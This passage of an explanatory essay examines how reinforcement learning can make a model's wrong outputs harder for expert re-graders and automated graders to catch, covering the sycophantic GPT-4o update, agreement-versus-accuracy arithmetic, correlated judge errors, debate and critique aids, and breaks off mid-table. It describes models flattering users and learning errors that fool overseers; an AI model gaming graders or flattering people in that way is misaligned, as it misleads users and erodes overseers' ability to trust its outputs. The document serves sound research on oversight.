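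In one well-documented case, training made a model worse while experts were monitoring it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's increased sycophancy to several adjustments that together weakened the main reward. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. Before the release, automated test results had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model had liked it. The only reservations came from some of the internal expert testers, who said the model's behavior felt slightly off.

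These testers were experienced model designers who spent a lot of time talking to each new version. Because they knew how the model should behave, they noticed something that hadn't shown up in the tests or the users' ratings. This is the clearest example of experts resisting a change that training had made attractive to other people.

But their objections were vague. Some of them worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, despite a few people's unease. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such judgments block future releases.

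An expert who re-grades single answers would probably have had even less evidence, since praise for one user's plan may be reasonable. If the grading form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", the expert also can't record that something feels wrong. The episode is therefore better evidence for having experts talk to the newest model at length than for the usual kind of re-grading. It doesn't give a false positive rate, because the testers were judging the model's general behavior rather than whether each answer was correct.

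### The comparison that is missing

The closest published work to the missing study is *ResidencyRL* by Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), who trained a Gemini model by reinforcement learning to hold consultations with simulated patients. An automatic grader with the correct diagnosis supplied the reward. Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained and untrained models on 97 cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of comparisons. It won 90.7% on how completely it gathered information and 75.3% on whether its treatment plan was appropriate.

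This study included real specialists and outputs from before and after training, but it measured preference. If both models miss a diagnosis, the clinician still prefers one of them, and that preference doesn't show whether the clinician noticed the mistake.

The preference may well have reflected real improvement. In a separate set of difficult simulated cases, the model missed a warning sign in 31.5% of cases after training, down from 45.5%. The grader that counted these misses had the right answers, but it was also the grader used in training. Real improvement also leaves few errors to study. On ordinary simulated cases, about 12% of the trained model's diagnoses fell short of the grader's standard for a good one. At that rate, 97 cases would contain around 11 poor diagnoses, too few to estimate how often clinicians accept them.

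A study of whether expertise protects against training would need specialists and non-specialists to judge wrong outputs to the same questions from both checkpoints. It would have to compare how much each group's false positive rate rises. A low rate among specialists is not enough, as these figures show. The first row is rounded from Wen and colleagues' programming task, and the other two are invented:

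| | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| Specialists, if expertise only makes them better judges | 10% | 28% | 18 points |
| Specialists, if expertise also protects them | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

In the second row, specialists accept far fewer wrong outputs than students do at either checkpoint, yet training misleads both groups by the same amount. Developers who tested their experts only on the older outputs would expect them to miss one error in ten, but the experts now miss more than one in four. First Proof and the experiments with doctors offer evidence about how good specialists are at only one point in time, so they cannot be used to distinguish the second row from the third.

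The time required may explain why nobody has run the study. If one specialist checked 100 wrong outputs from each of two checkpoints, and spent half a day on each output as at Harvard, the work would take 100 working days. Programming would be an easier place to start, because tests can be used to establish the correct verdicts. If experienced software engineers judged 200 programs for ten minutes each, as the students did, the work would take about 33 hours. A second group given an hour per program would help to show how much of any protection comes from expertise and how much from time.

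## When agreement stops being evidence of correctness

Without a study of specialists on outputs from before and after training, developers usually rely instead on how often the expert and the grader give the same verdict. Agreement is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing which outputs are correct. For the same reason, it can stay high while both judges become less accurate.

### Reliability and validity

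Judges are reliable if they reach the same verdict on the same output, and valid if that verdict is right. Two pharmacists who look up doses in the same outdated table will agree even when they approve a dose that the current guideline forbids. If two judges disagree about whether to accept an output, one of them must be wrong, but they may both be wrong even when they agree.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which language models judged an AI-written investor pitch for a company that would sell after-school tutoring in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, with praise for its formatting and revenue projections. But China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the researchers made the judges write down relevant knowledge before grading, Claude's score fell to 6.5, while Gemini's stayed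 at 9.9.

An agreement figure also depends on who counts as the expert. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) mentions an automatic judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

### How accuracy can fall while agreement stays the same

In this invented example, a policy writes 100 outputs before training and 100 after, and 50 are correct each time. The expert and the grader each accept 95% of the correct outputs. Each wrong output has either an open error, which they each accept 10% of the time, or a hidden error, which they each accept 90% of the time. Within each of these three classes they make mistakes independently, so knowing the grader's verdict on a particular hidden error doesn't help predict the expert's. Training changes the mix of errors from 40 open and 10 hidden to 10 open and 40 hidden.

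If each judge accepts a share p of a class, the two both accept p² of it and both reject (1 − p)² of it, so their agreement is:

correct outputs: 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

open errors: 0.10² + 0.90² = 0.82

hidden errors: 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82

The judges agree equally often on open errors, where they are usually both right, and on hidden errors, where they are usually both wrong. Replacing open errors with hidden ones therefore leaves agreement unchanged:

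agreement = (50 × 0.905) + (50 × 0.82) = 86.25 out of 100

The expert's verdicts change a great deal:

| | Outputs before training | Expert accepts | Outputs after training | Expert accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 47.5 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Open errors | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Hidden errors | 10 | 9 | 40 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 60.5 | 100 | 84.5 |

The expert's approval rises from 60.5% to 84.5%. The false positive rate rises from 13/50, or 26%, to 37/50, or 74%. To find the expert's accuracy, we add the correct outputs accepted to the wrong ones rejected. That is 47.5 + 37 = 84.5% before training and 47.5 + 13 = 60.5% afterwards. (Approval and accuracy swap values only because the example is symmetrical.)

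Developers would see approval rise by 24 points while the expert confirmed the grader's verdicts as often as before. They would probably conclude that training had worked, although the policy is no better. An output that both judges accept is also much more likely to be wrong than it was before training. Before training, they both accept about 45.1 correct outputs and 8.5 wrong ones, so 16% of the outputs they both accept are wrong. After training, they both accept the same number of correct outputs but 32.5 wrong ones, so 42% are wrong.

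Many researchers correct agreement for chance with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the judges would match if they accepted outputs at their usual rates but ignored what was in them. Correcting for it can make a large difference. The healthcare review cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of only 0.59. In the example, kappa falls from 0.71 to 0.48. But it would also fall, to 0.59, if training had improved the policy so that 85 outputs were correct and the rest had the original mix of errors, because kappa tends to drop when judges accept nearly everything. A fall in kappa is a reason to investigate, but developers can't tell from it whether the policy improved or the judges were misled.

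### Why more judges may not help

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if people vote independently and are each more often right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Independent here means that, for a given right answer, one person's vote doesn't change the probability of another's. Good judges can meet this condition and still agree often, because they are responding to the same facts. Their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness if, among wrong outputs, one judge's acceptance makes another's more likely.

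In the example it does. After training each judge accepts 74% of wrong outputs, so independent judges would both accept 0.74², or 55%, of them. The real figure is 65%, because both struggle with the same outputs:

share of wrong outputs both accept = (average acceptance rate)² + variance of the acceptance rate

Here the variance is 0.10, and 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65. The variance would be zero only if every error were equally easy to miss. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) traces this reasoning to Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 work on why separately designed programs fail on the same difficult inputs.

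Adding experts with the same weaknesses helps before training, when most errors are open, but not afterwards:

| | One expert | Majority of three | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 84.5% | 88.8% | 90% |
| Accuracy after training | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate after training | 74% | 78% | 80% |

A larger panel is more consistent, including in accepting hidden errors. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that a large enough majority still finds the truth when the factors judges share only add noise, but that no number of votes will correct the cases where those factors make most judges wrong.

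Repeated approval can also create false confidence. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analysed a process in which reviewers pass or fail the same label one after another. They proved that if a shared bias outweighs the reviewers' ability to spot a wrong label, anyone who treats the reviews as independent will become almost certain that the wrong label is right.

Someone who allows for the bias avoids this mistake but may still learn little. Suppose a wrong label that the bias favors passes review exactly as often as a correct one. If b is the initial probability that the label is correct and r is the probability that the bias is present, then confidence in the label settles at:

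b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r]

With b = 0.6 and r = 0.3, that is 78%, no matter how many reviews follow. A fresh label can change this if the bias affects labeling differently from reviewing. In re-grading, this would mean asking an expert to answer the question before seeing the policy's output, instead of asking one more expert to approve that output.

### What panels of language models share

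Experiments with language models confirm that large panels can contain few independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which gives:

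effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent errors.

More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested leading models from three companies. Each model was right on 91–93% of comparisons, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three best models alone was still the most accurate. A second judge is therefore most useful when it is accurate and tends to make different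 mistakes from the first.

Yue and Vance (2026) studied training rewards supplied by a panel of judges in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained small models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Judges set to be strict tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve such answers in the training data, and a Llama model trained on its verdicts then declined to answer 98% of the questions about former capitals it had known.

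A majority vote of five judges, set just as strictly, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. The two models trained on its verdicts refused questions on 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. The vote did not help because when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too. Yet the panel was better overall than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a test on mixed questions would have made it look like an improvement.

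This blind spot consisted of rejecting correct answers, whereas a misled expert accepts wrong ones. Yue and Vance also measured how much of a model's habit of giving wrong answers that a judge had rewarded carried over to new questions. For wrong answers that one judge favored more than the others did, 9% of the effect carried over. The figure was 26% when they included errors that the judges shared, and the answer's form and the type of question explained at least half of the shared part. A grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. If this holds for longer work, a style that every judge likes would carry over to new questions much more than one judge's mistake about a single fact.

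Song and colleagues argue that style accounts for much of the agreement between AI judges. They had three models from different companies score writing by 32 other models. The judges ranked the 32 writers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual pieces correlated at only 0.72. In a smaller experiment where each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation was about 0.24. Giving the judges the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) raised it to 0.62, although each still wrote its own criteria.

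Judges with different rubrics measure different things, so they could disagree even if each was right by its own standard. The researchers had no human verdicts to settle the matter, and the tutoring pitch is an illustration that provides little evidence of how common such failures are. The result about headings is still a reason for caution in on-policy validation. An expert who uses the grader's rubric may miss the same faults as the grader because the rubric omits them, and the two may agree more often without either becoming more accurate.

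### Whether people share errors too

Both of those papers concern model judges, so they can't establish that experts share one another's mistakes or a grader's. The best-known evidence about skilled people comes from software, where engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a program and trusting the majority. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such failures. By analogy, hiring experts from different hospitals may not be enough to prevent shared mistakes if they all learned the same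 shortcuts.

People may still be more independent than models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the comparison favors the annotators, because Kohli treated their majority answer as correct, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as the right answer.

A person may also be a better check on a model than a second model would be. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written medical cases in which doctors' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges unanimously approved 31 medical answers, but one clinician found only 74% of them appropriate and another 84%. Human and model errors are not fully independent, though. Amoei and colleagues note that breast lesions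 that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. None of these studies used outputs from a policy trained against a grader, and such training might produce more of the errors that people and models share.

### Four conditions that weaken expert agreement

An expert's approval is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the expert approves correct outputs more often than wrong ones. In the worked example, the expert accepts correct outputs 9.5 times as often as open errors (95% against 10%), but only 1.06 times as often as hidden errors (95% against 90%). Four conditions move this ratio towards 1 or make the expert repeat the grader's verdict.

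The simplest way for agreement to stop being evidence of correctness is for nobody to check the claim, as when neither judge opens a cited guideline. If polished wrong answers look better than plain correct ones, judges can even be more likely to approve a wrong answer than a correct one, and each further approval is then a reason for doubt. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) similarly finds that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

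Experts can also face work beyond their ability. They then have to rely on signs such as a confident tone or a familiar method, which may also sway the grader. A whole field can have the same difficulty if everyone learned the same rule of thumb. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models unanimously gave the wrong answer to 6 of 198 difficult science questions. Four of these were genuine errors, and each came from a convention or heuristic the models shared. Scientists who learned from similar textbooks might make some of the same mistakes.

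Agreement between a grader and experts is weaker evidence that the grader is correct if it learned from those experts' labels. Suppose the experts accept most answers that leave out half of a warning. The grader learns from their labels to reward such answers, the policy learns to write them, and the experts then agree with the grader. Developers can test the grader with experts who did not supply its labels, but this exposes personal quirks and not habits that a profession shares. Amoei and colleagues point out that even a grader that never saw these experts' labels may have absorbed such habits from medical writing.

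Finally, experts lose their independence if they see the grader's verdict or reasons first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Readers who followed wrong suggestions agreed with the supposed AI more often but were less accurate.

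The person who sets the official verdict can be influenced too. In *EduPanel*, the AI system's ratings of teaching videos differed from the experts' blind ratings by an average of 0.85 points on a five-point scale, but from the official ratings by only 0.55. A researcher had set the official ratings after reading both the experts' views and the AI's comments. Those ratings may have been more accurate than the blind ones, but some of the extra agreement could have come from the comments. Experts can also influence the AI. In one trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model matched all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

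### What disagreement can still reveal

Comparing experts with graders still catches errors that fool only one of them, such as crude exploits. Suppose the hidden errors in the worked example fooled the grader as before, but the expert accepted only 10% of them. Agreement would then fall from 80% before training to 61% afterwards, a drop developers could hardly miss. Agreement also remains useful for deciding which items to check first. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest.

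The grader and the expert also disagree when the grader catches an error that the expert misses, perhaps because the grader repeated a calculation. But developers who use the expert's verdict as the gold label will record this as the grader's mistake, and may adjust the grader until it accepts the error too. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements between a clinician and a model to an independent second clinician, without assuming that either was right.

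When an error usually fools both judges, whether they disagree about it depends on chance. In the original example, the judges disagree about nine wrong outputs before training and nine afterwards. A developer who thoroughly investigated every disagreement would find those nine each time, but would miss the wrong outputs that both judges accepted, which increase from 8.5 to 32.5.

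## Checking tasks, time limits and written criticism

An expert has to do more than read outputs and give an opinion to find the wrong ones that both judges accept. An expert who only has to mark an answer correct or incorrect can read it once, notice nothing odd and approve it. A checking task requires work whose result the expert can't predict from reading the answer, such as opening a cited source, running a program or redoing a calculation.

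Even a general instruction to verify can help. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two language models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts with 145 known errors. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when given ordinary review instructions and 22.2% when the instructions emphasized verification. These reviewers were not people, and they still missed almost four errors in five. A general instruction also leaves reviewers to decide what to verify, while a checking task is more specific and produces a record that others can inspect, such as the page the expert opened or the input they tried.

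### Four checks on one dose

Suppose a doctor asks how much of an antibiotic to give a patient who weighs 70 kg and has poor kidney function. The policy recommends 15 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, works this out as 1,050 mg per dose, and quotes a guideline. The quotation is genuine but applies only to patients with healthy kidneys. Two pages later, the same guideline recommends one dose every 24 hours for patients like this one, so the policy's answer would give the patient twice the right amount each day. The drug and the guideline are invented, but a pharmacist who re-grades such an answer could check it in several ways:

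| Checking task | What it usually catches | Would it catch this error? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the guideline and find the quotation | Invented sources and altered quotations | Only if the pharmacist reads beyond the quoted passage |
| Redo the calculation | Mistakes in arithmetic or units | No, because 15 × 70 is 1,050 |
| Choose a dose before reading the answer | Wrong conclusions and missing considerations | Probably, because poor kidney function is an obvious reason to adjust a dose |
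| Name the weakest step and check it | Conclusions that do not follow from the evidence | Yes, if the pharmacist questions whether the quoted dose applies to this patient |

A pharmacist who did only the first two checks would find that the quotation is genuine and the calculation is correct, and might then trust the wrong dose more than before. The instruction to open the guideline would work better if it included checking whether the quoted passage applies to this patient.

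The other two checks can fail as well. Choosing a dose first does not help if the pharmacist also forgets to consider the patient's kidneys or remembers an outdated dose. Looking for the weakest step does not help if the mistake is in a step that looks routine. Running a computer program is the equivalent of redoing the calculation, but it exposes only the failures that occur on the inputs the expert tries.

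### Checks that training has already met

Running a program on a few inputs is also a checking task, but in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment it often failed to reveal errors to evaluators, because the model had been trained with rewards from similarly simple tests.

A check can quickly lose its value when training rewards outputs for passing a similar one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 wrong programs fail on simple inputs and 40 fail only on large ones. An engineer who tries simple inputs catches 60. If the reward also comes from simple inputs, training discourages failures on them, and perhaps 95 of every 100 wrong programs will then fail only on large inputs. The same engineer, working just as carefully, now catches five. An engineer who tried large inputs would catch at least 95.

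The same could happen with sources. If the automatic grader checks that every quotation is genuine, the policy will earn little from inventing quotations but may still earn reward from genuine ones that don't support its claims. An expert who only repeats this check would add almost nothing, so the expert's checks are most useful when they differ from the ones in the reward.

When Wang and colleagues told a grader to quote supporting text and ignore bare claims of correctness, one trained policy's score fell by half. Using these stricter instructions in the next training run would be sensible, but the errors that still earned reward would then be ones the instructions don't catch. Developers who add an expert's check to the grader should therefore give the expert a new check to use.

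### Answering before reading

Choosing an answer first also prevents the policy's argument from influencing the choice. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who did their research after seeing a model's answer. In the study, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they made a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew the model was usually right, and its answers were correct 75% of the time.

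The research helped on average, roughly doubling the odds that participants assigned to the correct answer. But when the model was wrong, they became more confident in its answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not that claim supported the conclusion. The pharmacist who finds the genuine quotation could make the same mistake.

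Half of the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. This group answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. The result is only weak evidence against checking tasks, because subject experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to help. But it suggests that developers should not let the model being examined choose the checks.

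Another ten people did their research without any help from AI, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so such a small group can't settle much, but they apparently lost little by working alone. Their agreement with the model would also be more informative. If a person is right 73% of the time, a model is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, then on two-choice questions:

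both right: 0.73 × 0.75 = 0.5475

both wrong: 0.27 × 0.25 = 0.0675

share of matching answers that are right: 0.5475 / (0.5475 + 0.0675) = 89%

Someone who copies the model's answers always agrees with it, but those answers are right only 75% of the time. The 89% figure is optimistic because some questions are hard for both people and models. An expert's own answer can still provide evidence that a later approval doesn't.

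Some software already enforces this order. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before they can see the AI's. Experts can't write a complete treatment plan or research report before reading each output, but they could write down the few facts that should decide the case. The form should keep this first answer even if the expert later changes it. The dermatologists who answered before seeing an AI system's advice still abandoned many correct answers, and a record of such changes would show developers which outputs to examine again.

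### What time limits do

Developers need a fixed time limit to compare checkpoints fairly, but a short limit causes mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the relevant story, but that everyone with unlimited time got right. The questions came from a set selected for this pattern, so they can't be used to estimate how often haste causes errors. They do show that most hurried readers can get a question wrong even when it isn't too hard for people in general.

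Extra time doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, though. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to review short pieces of ChatGPT's code that other contractors had added bugs to. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, could run the code and look up manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes. They still caught substantially fewer bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues mainly blame short reviews, followed by unfamiliarity with particular code libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. More time would have done little to help reviewers who didn't know how a library worked.

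A time limit also keeps conditions the same across checkpoints. If experts spend 20 minutes on each output from an early checkpoint but only eight on each from a late one because a deadline is close, they will probably accept more wrong outputs from the late one even if training has changed nothing. Developers should set the same maximum for every checkpoint and record the time each expert uses. A minimum may also help, because in a third of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides.

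The time limit must also allow enough time for the checks. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), online workers rated the truthfulness of public statements and had to supply a web address to justify their overall verdict. They spent most of their time on that verdict, while a separate correctness rating, which needed no source, took three seconds on average. If developers base the limit on how long people take to give opinions, nobody will have time to open the sources.

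The workers' time per statement also fell over the first few statements and leveled off after the fourth, so experts should grade some practice outputs before the real ones. But practice can keep improving accuracy for much longer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people checked the same 1,918 AI-written sentences in different rounds. Their unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, which the researchers attribute to practice. An improvement that large could hide a real increase in misleading outputs, which is another reason to mix old and new outputs in every session.

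### Grading quickly and then without a limit

Developers can measure how much a time limit reduces grading accuracy by having some outputs graded twice. Experts first grade everything under the usual limit. Other experts then grade a random sample of the accepted outputs with as much time as they want and a list of required checks. Developers should mix in some rejected outputs so that the second group can't infer the first verdict.

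The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs graded in ten minutes each | 200 | 200 |
| Accepted | 120 | 160 |
| Accepted outputs graded again without a limit | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected the second time | 10 | 25 |
| Estimated number wrong among all accepted outputs | 12 | 40 |

According to the quick verdicts, the late checkpoint produced 40 more correct outputs. After subtracting the estimated errors, the number of correct outputs that experts accepted rose by only 12, from 108 to 120, so these errors account for more than two thirds of the apparent improvement.

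The second grading needs a fairly large sample. With 100 accepted outputs from each checkpoint, the increase from 10% to 25% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. With 40 from each, the margin would be about 16 points, so the increase could be due to chance. If grading without a time limit takes an hour per output, grading 100 from each checkpoint would take 200 hours, not counting the rejected outputs in the sample.

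As long as the slower experts rarely reject correct work, the gap is a minimum estimate of the errors that the quicker experts miss. A large gap means that giving experts more time would help. A small gap could mean either that the quick verdicts are accurate or that both groups miss the same errors. The second possibility should be taken seriously, given the freelancers who grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched. Telling the two apart requires outputs whose correctness is already known.

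### Seeing arguments for both answers

An expert who reads a policy's answer normally sees the case for only one conclusion. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether seeing the opposing case helps. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four difficult two-choice questions. Everyone could question a language model, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half first read two short arguments by a language model, one for each answer.

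The arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting its direct answers. But on the questions the model got wrong, participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate.

Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so another study should repeat it. It is still the more relevant result for detecting misleading outputs, and the overall average could easily hide it. The model's answers were wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so if the arguments improved accuracy by 16 points on those questions and had no effect on the rest, the overall improvement would be just four points.

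### Debate against a single adviser

Debate extends the same idea by having two people or models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other over several rounds before a judge decides. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is correct half the time. Ordinary re-grading is closer to consultancy, because the expert sees only the policy's output.

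Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about stories the judges could not read. Human debaters, who could read the stories, showed the judges short quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consulting one adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, there was no difference in accuracy between debate and consultation.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between models clearly helped human judges on similar questions. The judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single model as adviser and 88% with two models debating. The researchers also selected the models' most persuasive arguments and showed them to model judges. These judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters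 did, because the better arguments helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

This result is encouraging for anyone worried about training that rewards persuasion, but it depended on a tool that marked which quotations appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without the tool, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right. An expert using debate to check a medical answer would likewise need access to the sources.

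*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which people judged debates about less familiar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters and advisers were all copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

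The debate group improved more, but it started lower. The percentages imply about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, too few for the nine-point difference in final accuracy to be convincing on its own. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Discussion among the judges after a debate did not improve accuracy, but combining their separate votes raised it to 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted more.

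A single adviser may also make people too sure of their mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream scientific views and stayed wrong about a claim, confidence rose by 20.0% after they heard from one adviser and by 9.9% after they heard a debate.

None of these judges were specialists, and the researchers told a debater to defend the wrong answer instead of using errors from a policy trained against a grader. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of AI help for human judges don't test it on subtle, misleading errors. A policy may also argue better for the kinds of wrong answer that training has rewarded, which would put the honest debater at a disadvantage. For now, developers have more reason to try debate on outputs that experts doubt than to rely on it for every verdict.

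### Evidence without a verdict

An expert could also use an AI assistant only to find evidence. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance on a fact-checking task. Different groups of people saw different combinations of the assistant's web searches, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The main comparison used 280 sentences that the assistant was unsure about, and its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time.

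Only the combination of search results and selected quotations significantly improved people's accuracy, from 69.3% without assistance to 73.3%. People shown this combination did better than unassisted people when the assistant's verdict, which they didn't see, was right, and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the verdict was right but significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

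A short debate, in which the assistant presented a full case for each verdict, had no significant effect in either direction. The debate had no second round in which one side could answer the other, and people may have ignored it.

These findings support having the assistant open the sources and show the relevant passages, while the expert decides what they prove. But after participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. Specialists may resemble the practiced participants more than the beginners, so developers should test any aid with the experts who will use it.

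### Written criticism

A language model can also write a list of possible faults for the expert to consider. McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for code. In blind comparisons on code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time. Human reviewers who received CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They also reported more bugs that did not exist, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

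In a further test, they ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Reviewers who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

The critic both selected the answers people reviewed and pointed out what to look for, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 24% and 6% came from the written criticism improving their judgment. The test also relied on human opinions instead of known answers, and some reviewers may have believed in faults that weren't there. For re-grading, selecting the answers may be more valuable than criticizing them. A critic could select accepted outputs for a second expert to examine without seeing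 its comments.

Criticism can also make experts less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a study of conference reviewing in which four people read the same AI-written criticism and gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people in each group, the closer agreement could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the criticism had anchored their judgments.

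Experts should therefore record a verdict before they read any criticism, and another afterwards. The critic should also comment on some outputs known to be correct. If experts start rejecting those too, the criticism is making them more suspicious and not necessarily more accurate.

### Planted errors and errors the policy made

Developers can test all these safeguards by planting known errors in outputs and counting how many the experts catch. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each one. The contractors also tried to make sure that a critic model missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

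Because the location of a planted error is known, developers can ask experts to identify the mistake as well as reject the output. An expert who rejected half of all outputs at random would appear to catch half of the errors, but could rarely name them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *FindTheFlaws*, which provides solutions to difficult problems with subject experts' notes on what is wrong. They argue that a judge who rejects a flawed solution may not have found the real flaw, and that a method producing such lucky rejections may fail on harder problems.

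The main weakness of a planted error is that the policy didn't make it. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were usually more severe and harder to spot than naturally occurring ones. But a person had already caught the natural bugs in that comparison, so they were relatively easy to spot. Neither group represents the errors that matter most here, those that a policy produces and people overlook.

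A better test uses the current checkpoint's mistakes. Developers set aside problems that have known answers and that the policy has not trained on, collect the checkpoint's answers, and identify the wrong ones. They then mix these with correct answers in the experts' usual queue. They should include all the wrong answers or a random sample, because choosing the most convincing ones would overstate how often experts are misled. Having the experts also grade an earlier checkpoint's answers to the same problems shows whether their performance has changed.

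Suppose each row below contains 50 wrong outputs, and the last two rows cover the same problems. The figures are invented:

| Source of the error | Accepted by the expert | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by a colleague | 5 | 10% |
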